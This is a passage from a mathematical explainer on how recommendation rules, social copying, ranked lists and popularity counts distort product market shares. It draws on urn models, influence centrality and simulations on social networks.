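*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) describes sociologist Noah Friedkin's influence centrality, the average weight of one person's initial opinion in everybody's final opinions under the Friedkin–Johnsen model. It equals γ when all buyers purchase at the same rate. According to *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020), the measure appeared seven years before PageRank. The tutorial shows that everyone has equal influence when reliance is zero, and that influence comes to depend only on the network as reliance approaches 1. The random surfer in Google's PageRank followed links on 85 percent of steps, which corresponds to a reliance of 0.85.

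For a reliance of 0.2 and equal purchase rates, the walk gives

nγ_v = 0.8 × (1 + 0.2k₁ + 0.04k₂ + …).

Here k₁ is the sum, over v's direct followers, of the fraction of each follower's copying that goes to v, and k₂ is the equivalent sum for two-step chains. A follower who follows only v adds 1 to k₁, while one who follows a hundred people adds 0.01.

A user's number of followers can therefore be a poor guide to their influence. Bressan and colleagues describe a Google+ user with 243 followers who ranked 11,155th by follower count but 88th by influence. Of those followers, 34 followed nobody else and 14 more followed only two or three people. These 48 alone put k₁ above 38 and nγ at about 7. If each of the 243 had followed a hundred people, direct copying would have given the user an nγ of about 1.2. Bressan and colleagues also find that users with very many followers are reliably influential,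 and that a person can gain influence by being one of the few people an influential user follows.

A buyer's own reliance also matters, because the walk stops at v only when v chooses by taste. Somebody who copies on 90 percent of purchases passes 90 percent of the credit on to others, however many followers they have. *Dynamics of opinion polarization* (2022) reports the same pattern in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, where very central people either attract others or drift towards them, depending on how stubborn they are. In *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks*, Boudourides (2026) calculated how far one person with a fixed opinion would move everyone else on eight networks. The resulting rankings only partly agreed with rankings by network position alone.

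The influence weights also determine how much credit each buyer gets for a product's sales. In game theory, a member's Shapley value is their fair portion of what a group produces together, calculated as the amount they add on joining, averaged over every possible joining order. Bressan and colleagues define a game in which each buyer either takes part with their real preference b_u or sets it to zero, and the group's value is the product's long-run share. A buyer's Shapley value is then γ_u b_u, their influence weight times their preference. The long-run share is the sum of these terms, so each buyer adds the same amount in any order and no averaging is needed.

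In the two-buyer market, buyer 1 accounts for 0.54 of the product's 0.58 share. Buyer 1's own purchases contribute 0.45, and buyer 2's copies of buyer 1's choices contribute the other 0.09 (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9).

### Six social networks and a super-node

Bressan and colleagues computed influence weights on six real networks. They assumed that everyone buys at the same rate, and that everyone who follows anybody has a reliance of 0.2 and copies the people they follow equally.

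| Network | Users | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Google+ | 107,614 | 13,673,453 |
| Twitter, smaller sample | 81,306 | 2,420,766 |
| Twitter, larger sample | 41,652,230 | 1,468,365,182 |
| Slashdot, "friend" links only | 82,144 | 425,072 |
| Yelp | 365,759 | 1,288,031 |
| Facebook | 63,731 | 817,090 |

They then drew each user's preference for a product at random from a uniform, exponential, power-law or normal distribution. As mentioned earlier, Δ was always within 0.002 of 1 in these runs.

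This was true even though some users had as much influence as 80 average ones. In the larger Twitter sample, 0.6 percent of users held a tenth of all influence, while in the other networks it took at least 4 percent. But 80 average users are a tiny part of any of these markets, about 0.13 percent even on Facebook, the smallest.

In another experiment, Bressan and colleagues added a super-node, an artificial participant that every user follows and that always recommends the same product. It represents television, radio or mass advertising. Its influence weight was between 3.4 and 13.4 percent, depending on the network, and the product's Δ was between 1.053 and 1.497. This is the extreme case of the covariance formula, because by far the most influential participant has a preference of 1.

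If the other users' tastes are unrelated to their influence, a super-node of weight γ moves the share from s₀ to (1 − γ)s₀ + γ. At the highest weight, 0.134, Δ would be 1.13 for a product with a preference share of 0.50 and 1.54 for one with 0.20. A Δ of 1.497 therefore suggests a preference share of about 0.2. That is below the average of all four distributions in the first experiment, so some of these runs apparently used a less popular product.

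Social ties do protect a market in one way, by diluting the super-node's influence. If users followed nobody else, all their copying would go to the super-node, and its influence weight would be 20 percent. A user who already follows nine people directs only a tenth of their copying to it.

### Do social networks prevent distortion?

Bressan and colleagues conclude from the first experiment that social networks protect against market distortion. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, repeat the claim that social ties soften the recommender's effects, and attribute the lack of distortion to the proportional rule. But a proportional rule does distort market share in the two-buyer market. The experiment is also weaker evidence about social networks than it seems, because buyers' preferences did not depend on their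 positions in the network.

With independent preferences, the covariance is zero apart from chance, and chance averages out in a large market. The standard deviation of Δ is approximately

(sd(b) / mean(b)) × sd(nγ) / √n.

For uniform preferences, the first factor is 0.58. If sd(nγ) is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, the standard deviation of Δ is 0.0011 on Facebook and 0.00004 on the larger Twitter sample. Every user's nγ is at least 0.8 and the highest is roughly 80, so sd(nγ) cannot be much above 4. Even at 4, the standard deviation of Δ on Facebook would be about 0.009, so the experiment was very unlikely to produce a large Δ.

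It does establish that no single user dominates these networks. If everybody copied one person on a fifth of purchases, that person would hold about 20 percent of all influence however large the market grew, and the standard deviation of Δ would stay near 0.12. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) proves a similar condition for people who average their neighbours' opinions. Independent errors cancel in a large society if and only if the most influential person's share of influence shrinks to zero as the society grows. Who people choose to copy can break this condition. In *Degree-Weighted Social Learning* (2023), giving more weight to well-connected people makes the crowd less accurate, and giving them less weight makes it more accurate.

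Correlated tastes change the calculation completely. If ρ is the correlation between influence and preference, the covariance formula becomes

Δ − 1 = ρ × sd(nγ) × sd(b) / mean(b).

The number of buyers no longer appears in the formula, so the deviation does not shrink as the market grows. With the same illustrative values and a correlation of only 0.1, Δ is 1.03, about fifteen times the largest deviation in the experiment. Δ is larger for niche products. If 1 percent of buyers buy only a certain product and nobody else buys it, the same correlation gives a Δ of 1.5.

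The Gini coefficients of influence on the six networks, which range from 0.076 to 0.180, also limit how much market share a product can gain from unequal influence. The gain is largest when everyone with above-average influence buys only that product and nobody else wants it. It is then between half the Gini coefficient and the full coefficient, or between 4 and 18 percentage points on these networks.

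### Evidence on taste and influence

The closest tests of whether taste and influence are correlated concern hashtags, political leaning and gender, not purchases. Alipourfard, Nettasinghe and colleagues (2019), in *Friendship Paradox Biases Perceptions in Directed Networks*, compared the share of Twitter users who had used a hashtag with the share among the accounts that an average user followed. One step of copying would reproduce the second figure exactly. Of 1,153 popular hashtags, 865 looked more common than they were, though the most frequent bias was close to zero. In an extreme case, 3.1 percent of users had used #ferguson, but 12.1 percent of the accounts that the average user followed had used it.

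If #ferguson were a product that these 3.1 percent always bought and nobody else wanted, one step of copying at a reliance of 0.2 would add 0.16 × 9 = 1.4 percentage points. Its Δ would be about 1.5 if longer chains of copying neither added to the bias nor reduced it. The comparison is rough because people often pick up a hashtag from accounts they follow, so hashtag use already includes social influence, while b is supposed to be taste without it.

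Studies of fairness in PageRank offer another test, because they compare a group's share of a network's members with its share of total PageRank. The ratio of the two equals Δ for a product that everyone in the group always buys and nobody outside it wants. *Fairness-Aware PageRank* (Tsioutsiouliklis, Pitoura and colleagues, 2020) reports these shares for four networks, with settings that correspond to a reliance of 0.85.

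| Network | Group | Share of members | Share of PageRank | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books bought together | Left-wing | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| Political blogs | Left-wing | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Research co-authors | Women | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| Political retweets | Left-wing | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

The book network shows that like-minded clusters alone do not tilt the total. Left-wing and right-wing books link almost entirely to their own side, but they do so equally, and each side keeps its share. Among the blogs, left-wing sites linked to the other side more often than right-wing sites did, relative to chance, so the right gained influence. Tsioutsiouliklis and colleagues found the same in artificial networks. When both groups kept to themselves equally, each group's share of PageRank stayed close to its share of the network, but when only one did, that group's share of PageRank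 rose.

Large tilts seem to be uncommon. *FairRARI* (Kariotakis and Konar, 2026) lists group shares for 22 datasets, and in 21 of them every group's share of PageRank is within two percentage points of its share of members. Even a gap that small can matter to a small group. On the German Twitch network, a group with 3.8 percent of the users had about 3 percent of the PageRank, a Δ of roughly 0.8. The one large exception is again the political blogs, where a version of the data with fewer links gives the left-wing sites only 0.25.

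These gaps are much larger than they would be in Bressan and colleagues' experiments because they are calculated at a reliance of 0.85. If each further step of copying pushes the share in the same direction, the gap shrinks at least in proportion to reliance. At a reliance of 0.2, left-wing blogs would then lose at most 3.5 points instead of the 15 in the table, giving a Δ of at least 0.93.

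## What happens when the leading product is recommended more than its share

Unequal influence distorts a product's share only if buyers differ from one another. Suppose now that everyone in the coffee shop has the same tastes and the same reliance. Any distortion must then come from the recommendation rule. A's long-run share is a solution of the coffee-shop equation,

x = (1 − α)s₀ + αg(x),

and, as with copying from one pooled sales record, it equals s₀ if recommendation is proportional, g(x) = x.

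This holds even when buyers almost never choose for themselves. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) describes an urn from which someone repeatedly draws a ball, puts it back, and adds 1,000 balls of the same colour and one of the other colour. Each colour's share always converges to one half, although many people expect one colour to take over. The same equation describes a market with a preference share of 0.50, proportional recommendation and a reliance of 99.8 percent. The 0.2 percent of purchases that buyers choose for themselves bring the share back to s₀, though very slowly.

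Rearranging the equation shows what a lasting distortion requires:

s∞ − s₀ = (α / (1 − α)) × (g(s∞) − s∞).

The bracket on the right is the product's excess exposure, the difference between how often the screen shows it and its share of sales. At a reliance of 0.2, the distortion is a quarter of the excess exposure. The screen must keep showing A 85 percent of the time for A to hold 65 percent of the market instead of 60.

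### Stable and unstable crossings

Let f(x) be the right-hand side of the coffee-shop equation, the chance that the next purchase is A when A's share is x. On a graph, the possible long-run shares are the points where the curve f meets the diagonal y = x. With n purchases on record, the next one changes A's share by (f(x) − x)/(n + 1) on average, so the share tends to rise where the curve is above the diagonal and fall where it is below.

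If the curve crosses the diagonal from above to below, the crossing is stable, because a share on either side drifts back towards it. If the curve crosses from below to above, the crossing is unstable, because any small deviation grows. Hill, Lane and Sudderth (1980) proved in *A Strong Law for Some Generalized Urn Processes* that this distinction still holds when chance affects the share. If f is continuous and stays strictly between 0 and 1, the share has a positive probability of settling at a crossing where the slope of f is below 1, and zero probability of settling at one where the slope is above 1.

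In the shop, the slope of f is αg′(x), so a crossing is stable when

αg′(x) < 1.

If A's share rises by one percentage point, the screen shows A about g′ points more often, and the chance that the next buyer chooses A rises by αg′ points. A's lead then shrinks if αg′ is less than 1 and keeps growing if it is more than 1.

A market exactly at an unstable crossing has no tendency to leave it, but individual purchases are random. In Pemantle's sketch of the proof, this randomness can still move the share about 1/√n away from the crossing after n purchases. From there, the drift has a fair chance of carrying the share further away before randomness brings it back. This chance does not shrink with time, so the market eventually escapes.

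The curve can also touch the diagonal without crossing it. The share is then pulled toward the touchpoint from one side and pushed away from it on the other. *When are touchpoints limits for generalized Pólya urns?* shows that the outcome depends on the gap between the curve and the diagonal, divided by the share's distance from the touchpoint. If this ratio is above one half, the share approaches so quickly that randomness carries it across to the other side, and it escapes. A market can settle at the touchpoint if the curve is smooth, because the ratio then falls to zero near that point.

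### Always showing the leader

Fleder and Hosanagar model a two-product shop as a pair of urns. The first urn represents taste. Its contents are fixed, and a fraction s₀ of its balls stand for product A. The second urn is the sales record, which starts with one ball for each product. At each purchase, a customer draws a ball from the first urn and is then recommended whichever product has more balls in the second, with a coin toss to break ties. The customer buys the recommended product with probability α and otherwise buys the product drawn. A ball for the purchased product is then added to the second urn.

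While A is behind, its chance of making the next sale is l = (1 − α)s₀. While it is ahead, its chance is h = (1 − α)s₀ + α. These are also the only two shares at which it can settle, and they are the floor and ceiling of the general limit. Each is possible only if it is consistent with A's position: l must be below one half and h above it. Both conditions hold when

(½ − α)/(1 − α) < s₀ < ½/(1 − α).

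Within this range, either product can win, and the less preferred one can stay ahead permanently because it got ahead early. This is called lock-in. Outside the range, the preferred product always wins and ends up with more than its preference share. For example, a product that 90 percent of buyers prefer ends at 92.5 percent if the reliance is 0.25.

| Reliance α | Preference shares for which either product can win |
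|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.444 to 0.556 |
| 0.20 | 0.375 to 0.625 |
| 0.25 | 0.333 to 0.667 |
| 0.50 or more | any share between 0 and 1 |

### The chance of each outcome

The probability of each outcome follows from A's lead, its number of sales minus B's. The lead changes by one at every purchase. Once A is one sale ahead, it makes each further sale with probability h, and the standard result for such a random walk is that B ever draws level with probability (1 − h)/h. Starting from a tie, A therefore takes a permanent lead at the next purchase with probability

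m × (1 − (1 − h)/h),

where m, the midpoint of l and h, is A's chance of making a sale while the products are tied. The corresponding probability for B is

(1 − m) × (1 − l/(1 − l)).

If neither happens, the products tie again and the situation repeats. A's overall chance of winning is its term divided by the sum of the two terms.

If s₀ = 0.70 and α = 0.50, then l = 0.35, h = 0.85 and m = 0.60, and the two terms are 0.494 and 0.185. A's market share settles at 85 percent with probability 0.73 and at 35 percent with probability 0.27. The two terms add up to 0.68, so the product that makes the first sale leads forever in about two thirds of such markets.

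A's share averages about 0.714 over many replays, for an average Δ of 1.02. No single market is near that average. Either A's Δ is 1.21 and B's is 0.50, or A's is 0.50 and B's is 2.17. Someone who averaged over many such markets could conclude that the recommender had almost no effect, even though it either halved or more than doubled B's share in each one.

The average is so close to 1 partly by coincidence. A's average share equals (1 − α)s₀ plus α times its chance of winning, so it matches s₀ only if the chance of winning is also s₀. With the preference share still at 0.70, the average depends on reliance as follows.

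| Reliance α | Possible long-run shares | Chance that A wins | Average share | Average Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.775 | 1 | 0.775 | 1.11 |
| 0.50 | 0.85 or 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.714 | 1.02 |
| 0.75 | 0.925 or 0.175 | 0.59 | 0.616 | 0.88 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 or 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.549 | 0.78 |

The average falls because the market starts from a tie, so the first recommendation is random. When buyers rely heavily on recommendations, that random choice affects the outcome more than their preferences do, and the two products' chances of winning become nearly equal.

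A product's total market share tends to end closer to its average outcome when the recommender uses more separate sales records. In Fleder and Hosanagar's model, x is a product's share within one segment of similar customers, because many collaborative filters recommend what is most popular among a customer's nearest neighbours. If a market with s₀ = 0.70 and α = 0.50 has a thousand equal segments, each with its own record, A wins about 730 of them, and its total share is close to 0.714, with a standard deviation of only 0.007. If the same customers share one bestseller list, A's total share is either 0.85 or 0.35. The distortion within each segment is just as large in both cases, but with many separate records it mostly cancels in the total.

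### How an early lead becomes permanent

If the shop sells coffee for a while before installing the screen, the preferred product will probably already be ahead. The chance that the trailing product ever catches up is (1 − h)/h raised to the power of the lead in sales, where h is calculated for the leader. At s₀ = 0.70 and α = 0.50, if A leads by three sales, B has about a 0.5% chance of ever catching up.

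The same calculation shows why a better newcomer can fail. Suppose an established coffee has a preference share of 0.40 against a new rival, and the reliance is 0.25. While the established coffee leads, it makes 55 percent of sales. The newcomer has a 13 percent chance of ever catching up if it starts ten sales behind, and about a 1 in 23,000 chance if it starts fifty behind.

An early lead fades slowly under proportional copying when reliance is high, but under the leader rule it can become permanent. Franchini shows that a small deviation near any stable crossing shrinks like n^(−(1 − slope)), where the slope is the slope of f at the crossing. The slope is α under proportional copying and 0 under the leader rule, whose curve is flat on either side of one half. Once the lead is permanent, the share therefore approaches its limit as quickly as if customers chose independently, but more sales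 do not bring it closer to s₀.

The leader rule can also make the market less concentrated. At a reliance of 0.25, A's share falls from 0.60 to 0.45 with probability 0.19 and otherwise rises to 0.70. Fleder and Hosanagar show that concentration can fall only when preferences are sufficiently uneven. At that reliance, both outcomes are more concentrated than the preference-only market if s₀ is between 0.43 and 0.57.

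Even at s₀ = 0.60, concentration rises on average. The expected distance of A's share from one half is 0.17, compared with 0.10 without the recommender. Fleder and Hosanagar find an average increase for most combinations of preference and reliance, and they attribute most of the exceptions to the record starting with one ball for each product.

### Recommending by a power of popularity

Between proportional recommendation and always showing the leader lies a family of smoother rules. With a popularity exponent q, the screen shows A with probability

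g(x) = x^q / (x^q + (1 − x)^q).

The odds that the screen shows A are its sales odds raised to the power q. If A has 60 percent of sales, its sales odds are 1.5 to 1. With q = 2, the odds of showing A are 2.25 to 1, or 69 percent of the time. With q = 0.5, they are 1.22 to 1, or 55 percent. When q = 1, the screen shows A in proportion to its sales, and as q grows, the rule approaches always showing the leader.

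If buyers always buy the recommended product, an exponent even slightly above 1 eventually produces a monopoly, with one product making all but a finite number of the sales. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) reviews and extends the mathematics of this case, in which each product's chance of a sale depends on its past sales and not on buyers' tastes. If the exponent is between 0 and 1, all products end with equal shares, whatever their starting shares.

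Which product wins the monopoly is random but becomes predictable early. Gottfried and Grosskinsky review a result that gives the odds for two products that start almost level. With q = 2 and 20,000 past sales, the leader has about an 84 percent chance of taking the whole market if the split is 10,041 to 9,959, and about a 98 percent chance if it is 10,082 to 9,918.

Purchases made by taste change this considerably. For two equally preferred products, an even split is always a solution, and the slope of g there is αq. The even split is therefore stable when αq is below 1 and unstable when it is above 1. Franchini derives the same threshold for a model of wealth in which two people receive fixed wages as well as returns on capital. The wages correspond to purchases made by taste because they do not depend on who is ahead.

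When q is above 1, the slope of g never exceeds q. So if αq is below 1, f is never steep enough to cross the diagonal more than once, and lock-in is impossible whatever the preference share. Lock-in between two products therefore requires an exponent q above 5 when reliance α is 0.2, above 2 when it is 0.5, and above 1.11 when it is 0.9.

Below the threshold, the recommender exaggerates the difference between the products without reversing it. When preferences are nearly even,

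s∞ − ½ ≈ (s₀ − ½) × (1 − α)/(1 − αq).

With α = 0.2 and q = 2, the multiplier is 0.8/0.6, or 1.33. For a product with s₀ = 0.60, the exact equation is x = 0.48 + 0.2g(x). Starting from 0.60 and repeatedly substituting the result into the right-hand side gives 0.618, 0.625, 0.627 and finally 0.628, so Δ is 1.05. With q = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.89 and the share falls to 0.589, so Δ is 0.98. A rule that recommends the leading product less than its share therefore also distorts the market, in favour of the product that fewer people want.

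The long-run share of a product with s₀ = 0.60 varies with the exponent and the reliance as follows.

| Popularity exponent q | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.589 | 0.567 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.628 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 0.675 | 0.800 or 0.309 |
| Always show the leader | 0.680 or 0.480 | 0.800 or 0.300 |

Lock-in requires passing the threshold, but passing it may not be enough when preferences are unequal. At a reliance of 0.5, the exponent must be above 2 for two equally preferred products, but at least about 3.4 for a product with a preference share of 0.40 to keep the lead. At a reliance of 0.2, the minimum exponent for that product rises to about 61. At that minimum, the curve touches the diagonal without crossing it.

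Under the leader rule, by contrast, the same product can lock in at any reliance above one sixth, because the rule has a jump at one half. Franchini describes a response curve by Gelastopoulos and collaborators, who studied whether people react to an option's majority status as well as its popularity. In their model, a less appealing option can keep a majority if the jump is larger than the option's disadvantage in a tie. For the product with a preference share of 0.40 and a reliance of 0.2, the screen's jump is 0.20. In a tie, the product makes 42 percent of sales and its rival 58 percent, a disadvantage of 0.16, so lock-in is possible. A "bestseller" label that goes to whichever product is ahead, however narrowly, can therefore have an effect that a smooth rule has only at an extreme exponent. Whether people respond this way has to be tested by experiment.

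A platform can make the jump less abrupt by basing recommendations on a small random sample of sales. Suppose it draws three past purchases and shows the product that appears at least twice. A product with market share x is then recommended with probability g(x) = 3x² − 2x³. The slope of this curve at one half is 1.5, so two equally preferred products lock in only if the reliance is above two thirds. At a reliance of 0.8, one of them ends with 85 percent of the market and the other with 15. Larger samples make the curve steeper, so lock-in occurs at a lower reliance. A reliance of about 0.25 is enough with a sample of 25 purchases, and a reliance of 0.2 is enough with at least 39.

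### The squared-popularity experiment

Bressan and colleagues tested a power rule on their social networks to check whether their earlier runs showed no distortion only because copying was proportional. A buyer still picks a neighbour at random, but the neighbour now recommends each product with a probability proportional to the square of that product's share of the neighbour's purchases. The reliance stayed at 0.2.

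The simulations covered markets with two products and with ten. In each market, the average preference for one favoured product was k times that for any other, with k between 1 and 5. Each simulation ran until market shares were changing by less than 0.001, and was repeated ten times. The simulations also included, for comparison, a clique, which is a network in which everybody copies everybody else.

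The favoured product's share sometimes rose considerably when it had nine competitors. The distortion on the social networks was always smaller than on the clique, but it varied widely between networks and depended strongly on the product's initial advantage.

The coffee-shop equation indicates how large an effect to expect. The figures below are solutions to that equation, not the simulation results. They assume that all buyers have the same tastes, with q = 2 and α = 0.2.

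| Imbalance k | Two products: s₀ | s∞ | Δ | Ten products: s₀ | s∞ | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.703 | 1.05 | 0.182 | 0.240 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.786 | 1.05 | 0.250 | 0.342 | 1.37 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.832 | 1.04 | 0.308 | 0.408 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.862 | 1.03 | 0.357 | 0.459 | 1.29 |

With two products, αq is 0.4, far below the threshold. Only one long-run share is possible, and its distance from one half is at most 1.33 times what preferences alone would produce. Repeated runs should therefore give similar results, and they did. The standard deviation of Δ over the ten repetitions was always below 0.007, whereas lock-in would have produced very different outcomes across runs. However, with an exponent of 2, two products can lock in only if the reliance is above 0.5, so the experiment could not have produced lock-in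 on any network. It shows that distortion is moderate when reliance is low, but cannot establish that social ties would prevent lock-in at a higher reliance.

Δ is larger with ten products than with two because squaring reduces how often small rivals are shown. At k = 3, the favoured product has a preference share of 0.25 and each competitor has 0.083. If sales matched preferences, the screen would show the favoured product half the time, twice its share. In a two-product market, the screen would show a product with a quarter of sales only 10 percent of the time, because its single rival would have the other three quarters.

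Differences in taste can remove most of the distortion in this experiment, because the rule squares each product's share of one neighbour's purchases, not of all sales. Suppose 60 percent of buyers want only A, the rest want only B, and each buyer copies another buyer, who could be anyone in the market, on a fifth of purchases. In the long run, A makes up about 92 percent of purchases by the first group and 12 percent by the second. Squaring moves these figures to 99 and 2 percent but barely changes the average across all buyers, so A's total share ends at 60.1 percent. If the rule squared A's share of all sales instead, the total would be 62.8 percent, as it is when all buyers have identical tastes.

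This may partly explain why the distortion was modest, but it applies to the clique as well as to the social networks. On networks where following is one-way, users who follow nobody never copy, which lowers the average reliance and is likely another factor. Bressan and colleagues did not separate these effects.

The threshold αq = 1 also gives less protection in a large catalogue. Suppose a shop sells a hundred products that buyers like equally, again with a reliance of 0.2, an exponent of 2 and a single sales record. The outcome in which every product has 1 percent of the market is stable. But in a second kind of stable outcome, one product has about 17 percent and the other ninety-nine share the rest equally. The favoured product's Δ is then about 17, although αq is still only 0.4.

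To reach this second outcome, the product needs a share of nearly 5 percent while the others remain level with one another. Its sales are then so much larger than any single rival's that squaring them gives it a disproportionate number of recommendations. According to the equation, this outcome exists only in catalogues of more than about sixty equally liked products, so it could not have appeared in the two-product or ten-product simulations.

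## How ranked lists and popularity counts shift shares

In the coffee shop, customers made a fraction 1 − α of their purchases without following the screen, and those purchases pulled each share back towards s₀. Many online markets have no such purchases. In an app store or a music chart, every customer finds products through a displayed list, often with a sales count beside each one. The reliance α is then effectively 1, so the general limit no longer constrains any share. Preferences still affect sales, but in every choice they combine with list position and popularity.

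### The trial-offer model

*Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias* (Maldonado, Van Hentenryck and colleagues, 2015) models a market in which customers try a product, such as a song, before deciding whether to buy it. Each place in the list has a visibility, which measures how readily customers try a product placed there. Each product has a quality, which is the probability that a customer who tries it then buys it. A customer tries a product with probability proportional to the visibility of its place times x^q, where x is the product's market share and q is the popularity exponent.

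Let z be a product's visibility multiplied by its quality. Customers who try something and reject it leave the shares as they were, so the next purchase goes to product i with probability

z_i x_i^q / Σ z_j x_j^q.

Once the market has settled, this probability equals x_i. Dividing both sides by x_i^q leaves x_i^(1−q) on one side and z_i, divided by a sum that is the same for every product, on the other. For q below 1, each long-run share is therefore proportional to

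z_i^(1/(1−q)).

Suppose two products have equal visibility and qualities of 0.6 and 0.4. If customers tried both equally often and saw no counts, the better product would make 60 percent of sales, so its s₀ is 0.60. With q = 0.5, the exponent 1/(1 − q) is 2, and the better product's long-run share is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16) = 0.692. Its Δ is 1.15, and the other product's is 0.77.

| Popularity exponent q | Long-run share of the better product | Δ |
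|---|---|---|
| 0 (no popularity effect) | 0.600 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.632 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.692 | 1.15 |
| 0.75 | 0.835 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.983 | 1.64 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.67 |

In the coffee shop, an exponent of 1 caused no distortion and an exponent of 0.5 slightly reduced the preferred product's share, because some purchases depended on taste and others on popularity. In the trial-offer model, the effects of taste and popularity multiply each other. The better product turns more of its trials into sales, and those sales bring it more trials.

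Maldonado and colleagues prove that if q is between 0 and 1, the list order is fixed, and every product starts with a positive share, the market converges to this single outcome with probability one. For two products, the slope of the response at the settled share is q, so an early lead fades like n^(q−1) after n purchases. Shrinking the lead to a tenth takes 100 times as many purchases at q = 0.5 and 10,000 times as many at q = 0.75.

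### When one product takes everything

At q = 1, a product's chance of the next sale is its current share multiplied by its z and divided by the average z of everything sold so far. The product with the highest z is always above that average, so its share keeps growing until it has the whole market. This can be very slow. With qualities of 0.6 and 0.4, the weaker product's sales after n purchases grow like n^(2/3), so its share falls like n^(−1/3), and a tenfold fall takes a thousand times as many purchases.

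A better place in the list counts exactly as much as better quality. In the simulations by Maldonado and colleagues, first place has a visibility of 0.83 and sixth place has 0.48. If a page has two places with these visibilities and the better one goes to the weaker product, whose preference share is 0.40, that product's z is 0.83 × 0.40 = 0.332, and its rival's is 0.48 × 0.60 = 0.288. The weaker product then ends with 57 percent of the market at q = 0.5 and all of it at q = 1.

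When q is above 1, the market typically ends in a monopoly, and the winner depends on early purchases. The same happened in the coffee shop when buyers always took the recommendation. Leaving chance aside, the product with the largest starting value of z × x^(q−1) wins. With equal visibility and q = 2, the weaker product, with quality 0.4, wins if it starts with more than 60 percent of sales. With q = 1.25, it needs more than 83.5 percent. Its Δ is 2.5 if it wins and 0 if it loses.

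### Does first-glance appeal count as preference?

The model also gives each product an appeal, which is how readily customers try it when they see no counts. A song with a catchy title but a dull tune has high appeal and low quality. Without counts, sales are proportional to visibility × appeal × quality. With counts and q below 1, appeal affects the starting shares but not the long-run shares.

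Δ therefore depends on whether buyers' preferences include appeal. Maldonado and colleagues simulated five songs listed from best to worst, and the table applies their formula to those songs at q = 0.5. Both columns of Δ are calculated from preference shares in which all songs are equally visible.

| Quality | Appeal | Visibility | Long-run share | Δ if only quality counts | Δ if appeal counts too |
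|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.340 | 1.47 | 1.58 |
| 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.242 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.183 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.135 | 0.72 | 1.09 |
| 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.101 | 0.58 | 0.38 |

If customers saw all five songs equally well and saw no popularity counts, the fifth song would be the bestseller, with 26 percent of sales. Instead, it finishes last, with 10 percent. This is a correction if a song's appeal is a misleading first impression, but a severe distortion if appeal reflects taste. The fourth song gains or loses share depending on how preference is defined.

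List order and popularity counts also strengthen each other's effects. The first song's preference share, based on quality alone, is 0.232. Either the ranked list or the popularity counts alone would raise its share to about 0.267, while both together would raise it to 0.340.

### A fixed order against a popularity order

The shares above are for a list whose order never changes. Maldonado and colleagues compared a fixed ranking by quality with a ranking that always puts the most downloaded song on top, as the MusicLab experiment did. Their simulated market had 50 songs with qualities from 0.80 down to 0.09. Appeal was unrelated to quality in one version of the market and lower for better songs in the other.

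Under the quality ranking, each song got nearly the same number of downloads in all 40 simulated markets, each with a million customers, when q was 0.5, 0.75 or 1. At q = 1.25, different songs dominated different markets, especially when the more appealing songs tended to be lower in quality. The popularity ranking was much less predictable than the quality ranking even at q = 1, though lowering q to 0.5 made it more predictable.

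Ranking by quality also produced more downloads than ranking by popularity in every comparison. The gap widened as q approached 1 from below. At q = 2, when higher-quality products had lower appeal, the popularity ranking produced about a third as many downloads as the quality ranking. Maldonado and colleagues conclude that unpredictability comes from design choices (the ranking rule and the strength of the popularity signal) rather than from social influence itself.

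In their result, the quality ranking does better on sales and predictability, but predictable shares can still be far from buyers' preferences. The best of the 50 songs has a preference share of about 4.8 percent if only quality counts. At q = 1, the quality ranking eventually gives that song the whole market, about 21 times its preference share (Δ ≈ 21). The platform must also know each song's quality, which it can estimate from the fraction of trials that end in a purchase.

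Ranking products by quality does not always maximize sales either when q is below 1. Maldonado and colleagues give an example with q = 0.3 and three products of quality 1, 0.261 and 0.002. Listed in that order, the products sell 0.80 items per customer. Swapping the second and third raises this to 0.92, because the nearly worthless product in second place takes few sales from the best one. By the long-run formula, the swap raises the best product's share from 92 to 98 percent.

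### Which popularity orders can last

Analytis, Gelastopoulos and Stojic (2019), in *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes*, prove that under a fairly mild condition a popularity ranking eventually stops changing with probability one. They study processes in which each item's expected growth depends only on the current ranking. Roughly, the condition is that, for any two items, at least one grows faster than the other whenever it is ahead, and the better one can pull ahead after a tie. The leader rule in the two-product coffee shop is a special case.

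In one model of an online list, a user clicks an item if they look at its place in the list and the item is relevant. The click rate is the probability that the user looks there times the probability that the item is relevant. An order can become permanent only if each item's click rate in its current place is higher than that of the item below it. Every such order has a positive probability of becoming permanent, whatever the starting counts.

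Suppose users look at first place 80 percent of the time and second place 50 percent of the time, and the two items are relevant to 60 and 40 percent of users. With the better item on top, its click rate is 0.48 and the worse item's is 0.20. With the worse item on top, its click rate is 0.32 and the better item's is 0.30. The top item gets more clicks in both cases, so either order can last. The better item has a preference share of 60 percent, but it ends with 71 percent of clicks (Δ = 1.18) if it is on top and 48 percent (Δ = 0.81) if it is second.

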